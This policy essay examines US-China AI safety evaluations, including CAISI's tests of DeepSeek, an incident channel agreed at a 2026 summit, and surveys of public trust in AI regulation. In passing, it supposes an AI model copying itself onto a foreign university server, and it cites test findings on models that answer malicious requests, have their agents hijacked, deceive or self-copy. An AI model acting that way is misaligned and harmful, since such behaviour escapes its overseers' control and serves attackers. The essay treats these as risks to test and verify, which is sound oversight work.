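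Washington's presentation made these findings less persuasive. Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", but American models are also foreign to a buyer in Brazil. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. NIST's summary doesn't mention a comparable test for misleading American narratives, which might matter at least as much to a buyer in Iraq.

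In May 2026 CAISI published results for a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The table shows where the difference came from, using average scores for the mathematics tests and for the science tests.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
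| Mathematics, three tests | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Science, two tests | 82% | 82% | 88% |
| Fixing software faults | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Moving software between programming languages | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's model roughly matched Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the last three tests, which DeepSeek's report did not include. The puzzles and the programming-language test are not public, so developers could hardly have trained on the questions. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that favored its model, or the model may be weaker at long practical tasks.

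CAISI had good answers to the obvious suspicions about its evaluation. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running V4 properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven tests, a result that did not help American sellers, although in 2025 it had found an American model cheaper.

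Some doubts remain about CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4. CAISI gave each of its five subjects equal weight, so one hacking test counted as much as three mathematics tests, and it estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks. CAISI ran V4 itself on cloud-based chips, which is a fair test of the model file but does not cover any filters on DeepSeek's own service. Most importantly for a claim about responsibility, the evaluation measured ability and cost and included no results on refusals or hijacked agents, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether DeepSeek has fixed the faults CAISI found the year before.

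### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese laboratories also test American models, mostly in comparisons that include Chinese ones. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published an assessment of dangers including hacking, biological weapons, deception and self-copying, and sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. No model from either country reached the red zone, but most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing, has published comparisons of Chinese, American and European models since November 2025.

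These studies cover many of the same questions as American safety research, so a foreign reader can compare the answers. Political questions complicate comparison more in the official Chinese benchmarks, where refusing to answer may count as a success.

Access is less equal, because CAISI can download DeepSeek's models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies elsewhere whose majority owners are in China. A Chinese laboratory can freely test OpenAI's open-weight models, but it may have to use an intermediary to reach the strongest American models. If the laboratory reported a serious fault found this way, the American developer could reply that the intermediary had altered the model or the requests, and the laboratory would struggle to prove otherwise.

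### What would make a rival's test credible

A third country can repeat the parts of CAISI's report that matter to it instead of accepting or rejecting the whole. Large differences take few tests to confirm. If a laboratory in Nairobi sent 50 malicious requests to each side's models and CAISI's figures were right, it would expect about 47 harmful answers from DeepSeek's models and 4 from the American ones, a gap that is very unlikely to arise by chance. A small difference, such as the scores of 74% and 79% on fixing software faults, would take roughly 570 tasks per model to distinguish from chance.

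Outsiders need the questions to repeat a test. Developers can easily train models for published questions, but if the questions stay secret, foreigners have to trust the grading. A tester could publish half the questions and give the other half to a laboratory in a third country, which would run them itself. NIST is setting up a closed test environment for researchers, which would protect secret questions but leave an American agency in charge of them.

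Singapore would be a plausible host for a neutral laboratory. It organized a conference in April 2025 that led to a shared list of AI safety research priorities. The list's 88 signatories came from 11 countries and included Chinese researchers. In China Focus, Li argues that third countries can bring both sides together on acceptable terms. American companies could give such a laboratory access to closed models that they would not open to Beijing, and Chinese scientists could watch the tests without receiving the models.

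A tester is also more credible if it reports faults in its own country's models. A buyer in Jakarta has more reason to believe CAISI about DeepSeek if CAISI publishes equally detailed reports on faults in American models before American companies have fixed them. A Chinese institute would likewise be more credible if it criticized Alibaba. The tester should let developers reply and should publicly correct its own mistakes. Keeping ministers who promote exports away from the announcement of results would also help, though this would mean separating CAISI from part of its present job.

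### The incident channel and the November dialogue

The United States and China agreed at their September 2026 summit to establish a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The official statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in their name for the technology, which the White House prefers to call "super intelligence". Global Times reports in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the countries had already held a first AI dialogue that month, during trade talks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

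By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents a country should report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American model copied itself onto a university server in Chengdu, Washington could report this within an hour, wait a month for an investigation, or decide that one server was not serious enough to mention. Beijing could not call any of these a breach, because the published terms set no threshold or deadline.

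An alert could still include details that the recipient can check. If Washington sent the address of the affected server and the hash of the copied file, engineers in Chengdu could look for both within minutes. Finding them would confirm that the incident had happened, but not whether it was an accident. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

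The dialogue was due to continue in November. Bessent expected it to cover testing methods, but EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list them. Exchanging methods would let each government learn how the other says it tests, but not see any results.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the known outcome was again a principle, this time about the human role in military decisions, which Bessent described in AsiaOne. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. That account does not mention a military agreement. Neither account mentions inspections, shared test results or access to models. On the day of the meeting, Trump also opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global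 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Under the published terms, neither the channel nor the dialogue lets one country check the other's claims. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. As a modest step, each government's testers might still be able to run the same public questions on the same open-weight model from a third country, such as one from the French company Mistral, and exchange the raw answers. This would reveal no secrets, and it would show whether their laboratories can agree on a result when neither country's reputation depends on it.

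## How voters and foreign publics respond

Few voters or foreign customers would read an AI test result, even one that American and Chinese laboratories agreed on, but their opinions still affect what governments require of AI. A politician who wants to drop a safety rule to stay ahead of China needs voters to accept the trade-off, and a government that hopes strict rules will earn trust abroad needs foreigners to notice them.

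### Arms-race messages in 2018

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment in which the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how Americans respond to talk of an AI arms race with China. All participants first read that analysts believed such a race was beginning, with both countries investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles, assigned at random. In one, a National Security Council official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third included the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

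Participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. Only the Musk article made much difference, reducing agreement with the investment statement by 27%. The official's call to stay ahead had little effect.

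The race argument may still persuade voters despite this result. The control group had also read about the arms race, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more article, and the official may have been repeating what participants had just read. It is unclear why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, since both concerned war. Hawking's appeal to common humanity may have distracted readers from the choice between the two policies.

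A more lasting result is that people's answers to the statements on investment and cooperation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. If people had seen the two as opposites, the correlation would have been close to −1.

### Wanting both the lead and the rules

Recent surveys show the same pattern for civilian AI. The results depend a great deal on what the pollsters asked.

| Survey | What it asked Americans | Result |
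| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave 6 or more, and 37% gave 10 |
| Pew, June 2026 | How important is it that the US leads in developing AI? | 43% said extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Stricter rules, even if American companies become less competitive? | A majority chose the rules |
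| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | A majority chose the rules |

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives a "resounding yes" to the question of whether the public shares the White House's view that AI is a contest the country must win. Support appears weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), mostly because Pew uses a different cutoff. RAND's 72% includes people who chose 6, one step above the middle of the scale. Pew's figure would have been 77% if it had counted everyone who thought leadership was at least somewhat important.

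Pew also found large differences by age and party. Only 26% of adults under 30 thought leadership extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 or over. The figure was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats.

Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, asked what people would give up to keep America's lead in AI, which neither of the other organizations did. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most of the 2,702 registered voters the firm surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, but support was stronger among Democrats and independents. In March 2025, the firm had found that most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development.

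Many people must therefore want both the lead and strict rules. Pew found that 77% of Americans think leadership is at least somewhat important. If a bare majority of 51% would choose strict rules over the lead, then at least 28% hold both views. The two views are consistent, because someone can care about the lead but care more about safety, or can doubt that the rules would make the country lose its lead.

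That doubt makes the answers sensitive to wording. Suppose a voter values the lead at 10 points and a strict testing law at 4, and sees a one-in-four chance that the law would lose the country its lead. The expected loss is 2.5 points, so the voter supports the law. If the pollster says China will certainly get ahead, the loss rises to 10 and the voter opposes it. Change Research asked only about *potentially* losing the lead, so its majority may include many people who think the danger is exaggerated.

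Pollsters could test how much voters care about AI safety by asking about a specific trade-off, such as whether they would accept a 30-day wait for testing if it cut a six-month lead in public use to five months. They could also ask whether the issue would change anyone's vote, because voters who prefer strict AI rules but choose candidates based on food prices put little pressure on a senator.

### Safety and innovation in seven countries

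For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries through an online panel in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied randomly and independently in whether they aimed to protect people from AI or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. This design, called a conjoint experiment, let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

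People chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation (roughly 56% of the time versus 44%). Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs, which implies that people picked safety about 61% of the time when they had to choose between the two aims. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong, and varied more between countries.

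| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
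| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference, but leaning towards safety | Governments | National |

People who saw AI as risky and unpredictable favored safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made no difference. People with high incomes, university education and managerial or professional jobs favored safety less than others did, and most of the people who write AI rules come from that group.

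Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach fits public preferences less well than the Chinese or European approach, even among Americans. But none of their proposals mentioned China or a race, so Americans who preferred safety to "innovation" did not have to accept any loss to a rival. The Change Research question included that loss but was worded less carefully. The two results point in the same direction, which makes each a little more convincing.

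Support for international oversight again depends on the question. The public in the two leading AI powers was also the least interested in international rules, which seems bad for joint testing. But *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 Americans whom they would trust to oversee the most powerful AI systems, and the top two choices were a partnership between government and business and a partnership of several countries. These ranked above the US government, another country's government, a company and no overseer, although the same people had rated American dominance as very important. Americans may be indifferent to international rules in the abstract but still trust a body that no single government controls.

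### Trust in AI regulation and liking for a country

In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively (*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*).

| Regulator | Trust it | Do not trust it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

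Each figure is the median across Pew's 25 countries. The EU's median was still 48% in countries outside the EU, so its lead did not come only from its own citizens.

Foreigners' trust in the United States, China or the EU to regulate AI seems to depend more on their general opinion of that power than on how strict its rules are. The EU has the most comprehensive AI law of the three and is also the most trusted, but trust varies widely among people in the same country. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it. For China, the Turkish figures were 55% and 21%. In Poland, 61% of people with a favorable view of the EU trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavorable view. Pew found such a gap for China in all 25 countries surveyed, for the United States in all 24 other countries, and for the EU in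 nearly all.

In Pew's figures, 57% of Turks who like the United States trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who dislike it. Both groups are judging the same American rules, so their answers would differ much less if most of them judged by the rules. Suppose that 20% of Turks liked the United States. At those rates, overall trust in American AI regulation would be 21% (0.2 × 57% + 0.8 × 12%). If a popular president or the end of a trade dispute raised the share who liked the United States to 40%, trust would rise to 30% without any change in American AI rules.

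Trust in the United States and China to regulate AI also varied with politics and age. Among Australians, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% on the left. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China, compared with 21% of those aged 50 or over. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country and 43% trusted the EU. Trust in the United States was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (36%).

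Liking a country correlates with trusting its AI rules, but may not cause that trust. Some people may like the United States partly because they admire its technology, and optimists may answer both survey questions favorably. In 19 countries, people who were more excited than worried about AI also trusted American regulation more. The reverse, that people like a country because it regulates AI well, is less plausible because few can have followed its rules closely enough. The AI Act may have raised the EU's score, but Pew's figures cannot separate its effect from general goodwill.

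### China's rising score in 2026

*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) reports the results of a Pew survey conducted in 37 countries between February and June 2026. Pew asked about trust in foreign regulators in only some of those countries. Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% trusted the United States and 34% trusted the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China most.

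Pew surveyed different countries for the 27% and 43% figures, so the rise between them is not a trend. However, Miner (2026) found in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* that views of China had recently improved while views of the United States had worsened, and that most of the countries surveyed now preferred China. Moira Fagan, one of the Pew researchers, told Euronews Next that warmer views of China in middle-income countries probably contributed to their trust in its AI regulation.

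China's state broadcaster, CGTN, quickly used the result to promote China's AI rules. The headline of its article *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) omits that the finding came from 12 countries and regions, though the article gives the number. The claim is accurate for those places, but a foreign reader could easily take it as evidence that Chinese rules are better. It is at least as likely that people there had come to like China more, or America less, for reasons unrelated to AI.

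### Who leads, whom people trust and what they use

In another 2026 poll, the London consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI. In 11 of them, more people thought China was ahead of the United States than the reverse. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes these as clear majorities. That seems too strong, because Flanders-China's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the share in Canada, Britain and France only as "at least 40%". It also notes that Public First did not poll in China.

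People in Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States still put America ahead on AI, according to a poll reported in the Politico article *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026). Just over half of Americans held that view. A Pew survey taken the month the article was published found that only 12% of Americans thought the United States was more advanced, while 36% said China was. Pew let people answer that the countries were equal or that they were not sure, and half did. Those extra options do not explain the whole difference, because only a quarter of those who picked a country picked the United States. The two polls are so far apart that neither is a safe guide to how many Americans think they are losing the race.

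Survey respondents trusted AI models from their own country most. Japanese models came next overall, just ahead of American ones, while Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. None of the most widely used AI models is Japanese, so most respondents were probably judging Japan, or its reputation for making reliable products, rather than drawing on much experience with its AI.

Many people use AI models they distrust. Outside the United States, 19% of people said they distrusted American models, but most of them were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. Americans have behaved similarly towards China. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores after its release in January 2025. A few months later, only 13% of Americans told Pew that they trusted China to regulate AI.

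This gives developers less commercial reason to become more responsible. Suppose a company has 100 million foreign users, 19 million of whom distrust it, and three quarters of those stay because the product is good. The company then loses fewer than 5 million users to distrust. If better testing would win half of them back but delay each release by a month, the company might lose more users to a faster competitor than it gained. Distrust could do more damage with governments, which buy through formal tenders and can exclude a supplier. More than three quarters of Public First's respondents also thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, and better safety testing would not meet that demand.

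### When only the label changes

Experimenters can isolate the effect of a model's origin by giving everyone the same model and changing only where people think it comes from. Surveys of real users cannot isolate this effect because American and Chinese models also differ in price, language and quality.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, ran an experiment with 403 American adults in April 2026. Half read about DiscoveryAI, a new model from an American company, and half about ZhengheAI, a new model from a Chinese company. Both were actually OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants gave their opinion on one of two claims, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The chatbot then argued against their opinion for three rounds.

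Participants' average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36, where 100 meant full agreement. The model's supposed nationality made no detectable difference to this shift, and the researchers could rule out all but a small effect. Before the conversation, participants rated the "Chinese" model about a quarter of a standard deviation lower for honesty and good intentions, but just as competent as the "American" one. After talking to it, they judged it as objective as the "American" model.

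Participants trusted the model's motives less but did not resist its arguments more. Forgetfulness does not explain the result, because the final sample included only people who could remember the model's name and country afterwards. The researchers warn that labels alone may offer weak protection against foreign influence campaigns. But the experiment measured persuasion, and someone convinced by a chatbot's argument about social media might still refuse to give it their medical records.

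An experiment in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* bears more directly on trust. The researchers attributed an identical model to the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. In a separate experiment, messages presenting foreign technology as a threat reduced positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. The researchers conclude that people judge AI partly by the geopolitical identity it represents. This is compatible with the American result, since a label can change how people feel about a model without changing how they respond to its arguments.

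A survey in China suggests that trust in a government may affect trust in its country's AI. In early 2025, Huang, Jia and Pan questioned 405 people in mainland China who had used both Chinese and foreign models (*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, 2026). On a five-point scale of emotional trust, which covered, for example, willingness to share personal feelings, DeepSeek scored 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18. DeepSeek led by 0.43 points among people with high trust in the government's handling of AI, but by only 0.09 among those with low trust.

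People who believe that officials enforce AI rules may reasonably expect a domestic model to be safer. But patriotism could produce both beliefs. Because Huang and colleagues did not assign people to models, real differences in how well the two models work in Chinese may also have influenced the scores. The sample was young and included many students, and people who get around restrictions to use ChatGPT are unlikely to represent the wider Chinese public.

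### Testing whether a better safety record earns trust

None of these studies varied the safety record of a country's AI. Pew measured opinions of regulators but did not tell people what the regulators required. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the aim of a rule but not the country behind it, and the label experiments varied the country while keeping the model's performance the same. These studies therefore cannot show whether a government that tightens its requirements gains trust abroad.

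A suitable experiment would vary a model's country and its safety record independently. Researchers could recruit people in places such as Kenya, Indonesia and Brazil and first ask how much they like the United States and China. They would then describe a model, at random, as American or Chinese and as having a strong or a weak record, such as helping with 8% or 94% of malicious requests. In 2025, CAISI reported 8% for American models and 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model. The researchers would tell participants afterwards that the descriptions were invented.

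Because people often use models they distrust, participants should also make a choice with consequences. They could pick a model to help with a real task involving personal information, or choose one to use free for a month. The share of each group choosing the model might look like this.

| Model described as | Weak record | Strong record | Gain from the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
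| Chinese | 35% | 37% | 2 points |

These hypothetical results would give an American developer a good commercial reason to improve its safety record and a Chinese developer almost none. The reverse is just as possible in a country where China is more popular. If a safety record helped only among people who already liked the developer's country, it would strengthen existing loyalties without winning over anyone else.

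Such an experiment would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain from a better record. Detecting a 5-point difference between the gains for American and Chinese models would take about 12,500, because both gains are uncertain estimates. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed more people than that, but across seven countries.

The researchers should also vary who vouches for the record, since a good result might have quite different effects if it came from the developer, the developer's government or a laboratory in Singapore. To test national rules directly, they could replace the model's record with a description of its country's law, which would make outside inspections either compulsory or voluntary. They should repeat the study with officials who buy software for hospitals and ministries, since one official can choose a model for thousands of people and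 make a test a condition of the contract.
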